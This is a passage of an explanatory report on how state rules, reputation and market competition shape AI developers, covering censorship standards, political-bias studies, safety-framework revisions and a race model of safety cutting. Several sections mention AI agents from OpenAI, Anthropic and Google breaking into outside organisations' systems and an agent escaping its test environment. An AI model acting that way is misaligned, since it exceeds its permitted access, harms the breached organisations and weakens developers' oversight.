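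Baidu, Alibaba's cloud company and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, as did a research institute of the police ministry. The standard is formally only recommended, and its test methods appear in an appendix "for reference". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, questions in its *Translation Snapshot* (2025) how closely Chinese companies will follow such standards as they rush to develop new models. But companies must register a chatbot with the internet regulator before offering it to the public, so ignoring the standard would be risky. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, 611 generative AI services had registered by November 2025.

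The regulator also checks models after release. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes its 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI. The regulator reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had become better at blocking politically sensitive material.

### The American order against "woke AI"

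The US government has tried to influence models through its purchases. An order President Trump signed in July 2025, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), applies to language models that federal agencies buy. It calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, an evident reference to Gemini. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), the order also states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market.

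The order sets two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be nonpartisan tools. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

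The final exception could be broad, because a company that publishes its system prompt might argue that users can readily see any judgment the prompt contains.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued by the White House budget office (OMB) on 11 December, sets out how agencies should apply those principles. New contracts for language models must include them, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Sellers must at least provide an acceptable-use policy, documentation of the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. An agency can also ask about training, system prompts, filters and any changes made to satisfy another government. A seller that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. The guidance does not bind national security systems, and it expires after two years unless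 OMB extends it.

Unlike the Chinese standard, the American guidance has no question bank or pass mark. This makes it harder for the White House to dictate particular answers, but it leaves each agency to decide what counts as dogma. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The Brennan Center (2025), a legal policy institute, expected the order to promote censorship and make AI less reliable. The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury said the administration calls anything it dislikes "woke", according to *Trump's 'anti-woke AI' order could reshape how US tech companies train*. Because the order names one side's ideology as its main target, critics have good reason to doubt that officials will enforce neutrality evenly.

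OpenAI and Anthropic both published measurements of political bias that autumn, each using its own model as the grader. In October OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than earlier ones on 500 questions. In November Anthropic published a test that compares the help a model gives with matching requests from opposite political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 97% and GPT-5 89%. A month later, the budget office gave paired political questions as an example of a test whose results agencies could request. Both companies had worked on political balance before the order, so the timing doesn't show that the order led to these tests.

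### Measuring slant without a questionnaire

The main objection to measuring a model's politics with a questionnaire written for voters, which is the simplest method, is that the model's answers can change with the wording or the order of the options. A model that tends to choose the first option, whatever it is, will seem to hold opinions that it doesn't. People also rarely give chatbots questionnaires, so the results may not apply to ordinary conversations.

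In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models for descriptions of 3,991 politically relevant people, such as Edward Snowden, rather than for opinions. Each model answered in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported. The researchers then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what its writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". The first request resembles an ordinary question and gives the model no sign that anyone is testing its politics.

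Chinese models answering in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders than American models answering in English. The American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured people associated with equality and the environment, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty and central authority.

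These results mostly fit the title's claim that models reflect their creators' ideology. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were closer to Grok than to Gemini, which is hard to explain by the politics of the three companies' leaders. Baidu's model was more favourable to China and Russia than Alibaba's, perhaps because Alibaba wanted to compete for customers abroad. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes, because most developers reveal too little about how they build their models. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier.

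In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) examined which stage of training introduces slant. They compared seven small models (four from Chinese companies, two from American companies and one from the French company Mistral) before and after post-training. The models were given invented incidents, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft, and chose which country had acted more justifiably. The test covered 28 pairs of countries in English, French and Chinese.

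Bladon and Bent used multiple-choice questions, so they had to address the objection about wording. They measured preference in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the ratio between a model's probabilities of choosing each country. A score of 0 is neutral, and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1. They asked each question twice, once with each country listed first. Suppose being listed first adds 1 to a country's score, and the model's preference for China adds 0.5 to China's. China then scores 1.5 when listed first and −0.5 when listed second. The average, 0.5, is the preference for China alone.

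The study also asked models which country had acted *less* justifiably. A model that favours China should then choose the other country, whereas one that merely tends to pick the word "China" won't. The main results use only the 31 of 79 incidents where the preference reversed in at least 70% of model-language combinations. With a looser filter that kept 75 incidents, the effects were in the same direction.

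Before post-training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 for China in English, statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Afterwards it scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1. Post-training moved six of the seven models in the direction one would expect from the maker's home region, with 01.AI's model the exception, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance one time in eight. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. The models may also have had preferences before post-training that multiple-choice questions didn't bring out. The study is therefore good evidence that post-training gave Qwen a strong slant, but weaker evidence that models generally acquire their slant at that stage.

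### Refusals in Chinese models

Refusals are easier to count than slanted answers. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations under most settings. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Some of the Chinese models' answers were false, including one that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist.

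Chinese models might refuse more often than foreign ones because of Chinese training text, weaker technology or different customers rather than regulation. To test these explanations, Pan and Xu asked the same questions in English, and found that the language made much less difference than the country the model came from. The gap between Chinese and foreign models also shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that the Chinese models weren't just worse at answering. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, came out before China's generative AI rules took effect in August 2023, but its academic origins might also explain why it refused less. Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved that regulation is the cause.

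Every model received the same wording, so a badly phrased question can't by itself explain why BaiChuan refused and GPT-4o answered. Different wording could still change how often models refuse. For example, a model might answer a question that calls Ai Weiwei an artist but refuse one that calls him a democracy activist.

Chinese models also differ greatly from one another, so China's rules don't produce the same refusals in every model. *R1dacted* (2025) tested QwQ-32B, another Alibaba model, on 10,030 prompts about subjects censored in China, and it clearly refused only 13. A company may release a model that answers fairly freely for others to download and rely on filters in its own public chatbot. Counting refusals also misses the kind of slant that Qwen 2.5 showed, since a model can answer every question and still favour one side.

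The pattern also appears outside China. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT very often refused to discuss political figures when asked in Russian. Gemini's web interface also refused unusually often, because of its safety filters. Some of the refusals in the study were innocent, such as when a model said it did not know who the person was.

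### State media in the training text

A government can also influence foreign models without giving their developers orders, because its media become part of the text those developers collect. Waight and colleagues searched a large public collection of training text for wording from articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found it in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the copies.

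Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2, an open model from Meta, extra training on articles scripted by the Chinese government. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to that government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other articles from state-controlled media, matched by topic and date, had a smaller effect. The slant survived ordinary English-language post-training, which contradicts the idea that only post-training matters. Both stages may matter, with training text giving a model a tendency that post-training can strengthen, weaken or reverse.

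Nobody outside the companies can repeat this experiment on a commercial model, so the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. They translated the answers into one language and showed them unlabelled to nine people, who judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that had nothing to do with China, the figure was about 50%, so the Chinese answers were not just more positive in general. The pattern also held for questions from real users, although a model rather than people judged those answers.

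Across 37 other countries, each with a main language spoken mostly within its borders, models tended to favour the government more in that language than in English where the press was less free. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, later repeated parts of the work on newer models and found that all of them still favoured China's government more in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable in both languages, which suggests that its slant comes from more than Chinese-language text.

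xAI could remove Grok's bad instructions as soon as it found them. A developer that wants to remove the influence of state media has to find copied wording scattered across millions of documents, or correct the model's answers in post-training, one language at a time.

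## What reputation restrains and what it distorts

xAI had more to fear from Grok's praise of Hitler, which anyone on X could read, than a developer has from a model that is slightly kinder to a government in one language than in another.

### What a company expects to lose

The cost of a harm to a company's reputation depends on whether people notice the harm, whether they trace it to the company, and how much the company then loses. A simple model multiplies the three:

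expected reputational cost = chance that people notice × chance that they trace it × loss if they do

Suppose a chatbot might tell a racist joke to a user who posts a screenshot, or give slightly bad medical advice to millions of people, some of whom then see a doctor too late. The numbers below are invented and assume that a company blamed for a harm loses an amount equal to that harm.

| | Racist joke | Bad medical advice |
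|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm, and loss if people trace it | 10 | 200 |
| Chance that people notice | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance that they trace it to the company | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Expected reputational cost | 8.1 | 4 |
| Cost as a share of the harm | 81% | 2% |

The bad advice does twenty times as much harm as the joke but costs the company about half as much. If preventing either one costs 5, a company that cared only about its reputation would prevent the joke but not the bad advice. Its testers would write many tests for slurs and few for small medical errors, and every year without a scandal would seem to confirm their choice.

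A company can also cut its expected cost without doing less harm. If it stops letting researchers study conversations about health, and the chance that anyone notices the bad advice falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the expected cost halves to 2 while patients are no better off. If an outside study instead raises the chance of notice to 0.5 and the chance of tracing to 0.8, the expected cost becomes 80, and spending 5 on prevention is well worthwhile. So people who measure diffuse harms can change what a company does even where no law requires it to act.

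A company's loss from a damaged reputation is limited, because it can't lose more than everything it has. If the company is worth 1,000 units, it loses no more from a catastrophe that does 1,000,000 units of harm than from one that does 1,000. Executives may dread a catastrophe for other reasons, but concern for the company's reputation adds little protection against the very worst outcomes.

Google's response to a scandal over its Photos service fits the model. In 2015 the service labelled pictures of a Black software developer and his friend as "gorillas". *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation carried by Insurance Journal, reports that three years later Google said it had not fixed the underlying technology. Instead, it had removed all results for the search terms "gorilla", "chimp" and "monkey". That prevented another embarrassing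 screenshot, but it would not have corrected any other mistakes the software made about Black people.

The model is better for comparing harms than for forecasting losses, because nobody knows the three numbers in advance. A press officer and a safety researcher at the same company would guess them differently.

### How reputation slowed early releases and then hurried one

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually coherent text, but withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". The company first published a version 8% of the full size, then one about a quarter of the full size, according to MIT Technology Review. It released the complete model that November.

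OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model at first partly because it feared misuse, but it also had other motives. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral dissertation based on 42 interviews with people in AI research, includes the account of a senior OpenAI employee under the name Cameron. While waiting in an airport, Cameron had used GPT-2 to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and was startled by how good it was. Cameron also called the decision to withhold the model "a symbolic thing", a way to begin changing how researchers publish before models became more dangerous. Google researchers had just listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a related model, and OpenAI's staff hoped to frame the debate before anyone else did.

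Many researchers accused OpenAI of hype. Shevlane explains that a developer can hardly avoid this accusation, because anyone who warns that a model has a dangerous new ability is also claiming credit for building something new. OpenAI was raising money from investors at the time, so the suspicion was reasonable, but the fundraising doesn't show that the warning was insincere.

OpenAI's public stance affected other developers, including some who did not share its fears. The Israeli company AI21 followed OpenAI's release schedule even though it thought the risk of fake news was overstated. A university team had built Grover, a model designed to write fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it. Its lead author was not worried about the model, but held back the largest version at first because releasing it might "rub people the wrong way". Cameron said Nvidia kept one of its models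 private for public relations reasons, but this is second-hand, since Shevlane could not interview the people behind the large companies' models.

Shevlane estimates that staged release delayed malicious users' ability to download a comparable model by about four to seven months. By the time of its August report, OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions it had released and knew of five groups that had reproduced the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. The absence of misuse could mean the precaution worked or was unnecessary.

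Google was more cautious than OpenAI, and for longer. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal report, describes how Google researchers Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer pressed the company to release a chatbot first called Meena and later LaMDA. Executives refused several times, at least once on the grounds that it did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. According to current and former employees, executives also worried, after years of controversy over AI, that a public demonstration could hurt Google's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. They had seen Microsoft withdraw its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users goaded it into supporting Hitler.

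An offensive answer would have harmed Google far more than a new company with no search business to protect. De Freitas and Shazeer left Google in late 2021 and released a chatbot through their own start-up, so similar products reached the market even though Google's caution kept LaMDA from the public.

After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google also had to worry about looking slow. Insurance Journal reports that by December Google's leaders had declared a "code red". Employees said the leaders thought the public might forgive the faults of new products if Google called them "experiments". In terms of the model, the label was an attempt to reduce the loss from a mistake without making the mistake less likely. Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told her group that products still had to score 100% on child safety, but 80 or 85% might be enough on fairness.

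Before the new chatbot, Bard, launched publicly in March 2023, one employee who tested it wrote that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another that some of its answers about scuba diving could kill someone. Nearly 7,000 people saw an internal message that called Bard "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. According to people familiar with the matter, Gennai overruled her own reviewers, who had concluded that Bard was not ready. She said she had added to their list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with extra safeguards.

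The mistake that hurt Google most came in a promotional video in February, when Bard gave a wrong answer about which satellite took the first pictures of a planet outside the Solar System. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value in a day, Reuters (2023) reported. The error was only part of the reason, since a Google event had also disappointed investors who feared the company was losing ground to Microsoft. But the error was public, easy to check and clearly Google's. The diving advice was much more dangerous, but outsiders learned of it only when journalists obtained the internal messages.

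Competition and reputation are hard to separate here, because looking slow matters most when customers and investors can choose a competitor. A threat to its sales could explain why Google hurried, even if it had cared nothing for its image. The "experiment" label is better evidence that reputation had an effect, since it was meant to influence whom people would blame.

### Promises and practice

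In 2021 Google promised to double the size of its AI ethics team. Two years later, current and former workers told Bloomberg that the team was powerless and demoralised, and that managers had told safety and ethics staff not to get in the way of new AI products. Most products needed no ethics review. Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in those teams.

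The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered an explanation for such gaps in 1977. They argued that organisations adopt the departments, policies and job titles that outsiders expect of a respectable organisation, whether or not these help with the work, because they bring funding, recruits and trust. But following the official structure fully may slow the work down or conflict with other demands, so the organisation keeps the structure for outsiders to see and lets staff carry on much as before. It also discourages close inspection, which would expose the gap. This separation of official structure from daily work is called decoupling, and the planning charts that impressed the Polaris missile programme's overseers are an example.

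*Safety-washing*, a term modelled on "greenwashing", means using talk of safety to look responsible while making the same decisions as before. It is a more serious accusation than decoupling because it usually implies that the company is doing this knowingly. Decoupling can happen without that intent, since Google may have meant its promise in 2021 and abandoned it under pressure in 2022. The result for Bard's users would be the same either way, but the remedy differs. When someone points out the gap, a company that has drifted from its promise may correct itself, while one that never meant to keep it will probably change only its wording.

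An empty policy can also gain force over time. Staff can quote it in an argument, journalists can compare it with what the company does, and legislators can make it binding, as California has done with safety frameworks. Some of Google's product staff blamed its public commitment to ethics for its slowness in bringing AI to market. If they were right, the commitment restrained the company, at least until the code red.

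### How well companies keep their promises

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, on matters such as testing models, protecting them from theft and reporting their limits. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept these commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed in 363 of 480 cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

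| Company | Share of the 30 points |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average score was 53%. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. Eleven scored zero for securing *model weights*, the numerical settings that a thief would need to copy a model. The reputational model predicts roughly this pattern, since customers see a list of abilities but never see the security measures. There are also innocent explanations for the zeros, since some of these companies hardly develop models of their own, and describing security measures in detail can help attackers.

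Wang and colleagues measured what companies had documented, so a low score may mean only that a company published little, and a high one doesn't rule out decoupling. Google was one of only two companies to earn the point for empowering trust and safety teams, because it had built safety assessments into its pre-launch process. But reviewers had assessed Bard before its launch in 2023, and their assessment did not stop the launch. Google may have given reviewers more power between then and the end of 2024, but the published documents could not show whether it had. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety groups. The study used no leaked documents, so Meta's score could not reflect the internal rules that allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child.

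The study also can't show whether the White House commitments changed anything. The companies that signed first scored 69% on average, against 45% for the second group, but the researchers suspect that these companies' business practices already fitted the commitments better. Measuring the effect of the commitments would require knowing what each company was doing before it signed. The researchers recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after signing, what they have done to meet each commitment.

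A more recent rating relies on expert judgement instead of yes-or-no questions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks a panel of reviewers to grade AI companies. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic ranked first of nine with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. OpenAI and Anthropic had shared the top grade of C+ in the December 2025 edition, according to a Los Angeles Times report carried by Magzter.

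In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the companies did best at sharing information, with grades from B+ to D-. They did worst on existential safety, their preparation for AI that could threaten humanity. The best grade there was a D+, and six of the nine companies failed. Publishing a report is an easy way to earn credit, but a plan for controlling AI far more capable than people may not exist, as Anthropic's Evan Hubinger has admitted about his own field. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades do not certify how safely any particular model behaves in use. Tests of the models themselves, such as measurements of how often they cheat, can show that better.

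### How Anthropic and OpenAI revised their safety frameworks

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include an unusually demanding promise. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which said the company's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards Anthropic would need at each level to keep the risk acceptable.

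Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. It opens with recommendations for the whole industry, then covers the company's own safety roadmap, its risk reports and reviews by outsiders. An appendix contains commitments related to competitors. The latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has the same structure.

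Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone might make the world less safe. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's announcement as saying that if it stopped while less careful companies carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic had hoped that the industry would come to agree about the risks, but it had not. Firstpost reported that the company also told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic (2026) said that it also wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

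The argument about pausing alone may be right, but it applied just as well in 2023. If every company stopped together, keeping a promise to stop would put Anthropic at little disadvantage. The promise mattered if rivals carried on, and that is the case in which Anthropic withdrew it. The change is a clear loss for anyone who relied on Anthropic to stop. It may still help outsiders find out what the company is doing, because they can learn more from published risk reports than from a promise whose conditions only the company can judge.

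thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes how many outside observers concluded that Anthropic had broken its commitments, and how some decided that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who worked on the policy, asks readers to judge each change on its merits instead. Its author would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first version had they held a stricter view of later changes, and worries that critics make companies afraid to admit mistakes or drop rules that aren't working.

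Both sides have a point, and an example with invented numbers shows why they conflict. Suppose a company would lose 50 by keeping a promise to pause, 80 in trust by breaking it during a crisis, and 10 by rewriting it a few months earlier. The company will rewrite it. If critics raise the loss from rewriting to 60, the company will keep its promise, but next time it will promise less. A fixed notice period would be a better compromise. If a weaker policy applied only to models whose training began at least a year after it was announced, a company could still correct a bad rule, but it couldn't drop a good one just as it became hard to follow.

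Legal enforcement creates the same difficulty. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to comply with their published frameworks, which gives them a reason to be cautious about what they commit to. Anthropic revised its policy the following month, but it did not cite the law as a reason, and competition is enough to explain the change.

OpenAI had already revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 to say that it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

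OpenAI reasons that its safeguards prevent little harm if anyone can already get the same dangerous help from an unprotected model. But under a rule like OpenAI's, a single careless developer could lower standards across the industry. If three companies had safeguards of strength 80, 75 and 40 on some common scale, the first two could both drop to just above 40. Anthropic warned that the weakest developers would set the pace if careful ones stopped, but this rule would let them set the level of protection even if everyone kept going.

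The clause's best feature is the requirement to acknowledge an adjustment publicly. People would notice the change and know who made it, so OpenAI's reputation would suffer the full damage as soon as it lowered its standards. The condition about overall risk is the weakest, because OpenAI itself judges whether it is met.

Axios reported that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. But a framework can still restrain a company. OpenAI's required it to slow work on Astra in August 2026, and it did. Companies can also slow down or stop without having promised to. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests went badly, and Anthropic announced in December that it was slowing its next model, ten months after giving up its commitment to pause.

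### Whether companies pay for being candid

OpenAI disclosed its own agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that one of its recent models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, asked both companies for information (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The Commission's Henna Virkkunen said the questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). By early December the Commission was assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI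 and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

Bot Mutiny cites Euronews as saying that the AI Office sent its questions because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. On that account, the companies' problem was that they had disclosed too little, so the questions don't show that Europe is punishing them for their honesty. Regulators would also have good reason to investigate a break-in however they heard of it. To judge whether honesty hurt the companies, we would have to compare them with a company that had a similar incident and kept quiet, and if there is one, outsiders don't know about it.

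A company deciding whether to disclose an incident has to weigh the certain damage from bad publicity against the possible damage from being caught hiding it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that disclosing does 6 units of damage, while hiding the incident does 15 if outsiders find out and none if they don't. Disclosing does less expected damage when the chance of discovery is above 6/15, or 40%. When an agent breaks into another company, the chance is high because the victim may detect the attack and announce it. When an agent leaves its test environment but stays inside the developer's own network, no outsider sees anything, so the chance is much lower. If it is 10%, hiding the incident does only 1.5 units of expected damage. The incidents that become public are therefore likely to be the ones that were hardest to hide.

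Fines change this calculation. If a regulator adds a fine of *f* when the company discloses an incident and *g* when it hides one and outsiders discover it, disclosure is cheaper when the chance of discovery is above

(6 + *f*) / (15 + *g*).

A fine of 4 for any incident, disclosed or hidden, raises the threshold from 40% to 53%, so the company will hide more incidents. A fine of 4 for a disclosed incident and 20 for a hidden one lowers it to 29%. A regulator can therefore punish disclosed incidents without discouraging disclosure, provided it punishes concealment much more heavily. Protecting employees who report incidents also encourages disclosure, because it raises the chance that a hidden incident will be discovered.

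Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies to the European cases, and that some argue an exemption for research covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the companies volunteered information about conduct that the Act did not regulate, and other developers would learn from a penalty to consult their lawyers before disclosing anything. Otherwise, the companies may have had a legal duty to tell the regulator about a serious incident, and they deserve less credit for doing so.

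American aviation has a partial solution. Pilots who report their own unintentional rule violations within ten days to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. A similar arrangement in AI would suit escapes that harmed nobody outside the company, which are also the easiest to hide. Breaking into another organisation's computers would probably be too serious to qualify.

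## How much these forces explain compared with market competition

Many people who follow the AI industry think that procedures, office politics, beliefs and reputation make little difference, because only companies that chase profit can afford to build frontier models. If they are right, anyone who wants to know what developers will do next should study their investors rather than their boards or safety teams.

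### The case that only profit matters

Frontier models need so much computing that only large technology companies and very rich investors can pay for it, and they expect a return. An investor who fears that a developer might withhold a finished model for the good of humanity can fund a rival that would sell it. A developer that wants to stay at the frontier must therefore act like a profit-maximising company, whatever its founders believe. If it refuses, it loses its chips, and then its researchers leave for companies that have them. The market removes companies that behave differently, so this happens even if nobody is greedy.

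This view fits several of the cases so far. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, but Microsoft's money and computers helped reverse the dismissal. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause after rivals kept going. Companies with very different owners and charters have also had similar failures. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' systems, and in September 2026 Google announced that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, according to a list of that summer's events in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026). Similar commercial pressure could explain these failures, but so could similar training methods.

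A company that cared only about profit would still do some safety work, because customers want models that are reliable and follow instructions. So a large safety budget doesn't prove that a company cares about anything besides profit.

The profit-only view is weaker where it assumes that the market quickly removes companies that behave differently. Google can pay for AI out of its advertising revenue, and no shareholder can outvote Mark Zuckerberg at Meta. Companies with that much protection can make unprofitable choices for years. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning after the recent incidents. A defender of the view could reply that more break-ins would have driven away customers, and that slowing down is less of a disadvantage when a main rival does the same. These replies are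 reasonable, but with enough of them the view would fit anything a company did. Its defenders should say in advance how large a sacrifice would change their minds. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is a good candidate for such a sacrifice.

### A race in which every team cuts safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how competition could make developers careless. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions lower a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

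Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large *μ* means that skill mostly decides the race, and a small *μ* means that a team can win by cutting corners.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se*, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team then gains *e* from owning it. The gain from cutting is therefore *εse*/*μ*. The cost is *ε*/*n*, the added risk of disaster multiplied by the chance that this team wins. Teams have no reason to cut further when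 the gain equals the cost, which happens at

*s* = *μ*/(*en*).

If *μ* is at least as large as *en*, they take every precaution. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge about capability makes the race more dangerous. Teams that know only their own capability take risks with safety if that capability is low. If everyone's capability is public, the leader sets its safety at Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead accepts a 70% chance of disaster. Real developers publish benchmark scores with their releases, so they are closer to this case than to total ignorance. This is a reason to be cautious about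 publishing capability results, but not safety tests, which needn't reveal how close a rival is.

Adding teams usually raises the risk, but not always. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a great deal (*μ* = 10, *e* = 1), going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

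The model treats each team as a single actor with one safety level. It also gives all teams the same enmity, so when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level, and the model can't represent a careful company competing with a careless one. A real company's safety level also depends on launch dates, sign-off rules and bargains between departments, so it can fall even if no rival has done anything. Slow procedures can also protect safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach the dangerous outcome by each cutting safety a little, seeing the others do the same, and cutting again. A company that needs a year to change its rules would respond to those cuts much more slowly.

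The race model also supports the profit-only view less than it first appears. In the formula for *s*, enmity matters exactly as much as the number of teams. With five teams and *μ* = 2, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. The number of teams is a fact about the market, but enmity depends partly on what people believe about their rivals. Staff who are convinced that another company would be reckless with powerful AI will give up more safety to beat it.

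### Two objections to Allison

Graham Allison explained government decisions by procedure and bargaining. Political scientists have raised objections that also apply to companies. Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, argued that Allison underrated the president, who appoints department heads, decides whom to listen to and can dismiss anyone who disagrees. Robert Kennedy's post gave him no claim to a role in the Cuban missile crisis, but the president, his brother, wanted his advice. Officials' jobs also predicted their views badly. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, first called for a diplomatic response to the missiles, and in 1966 and 1967 he argued for diplomacy in Vietnam while the secretary of state defended the military.

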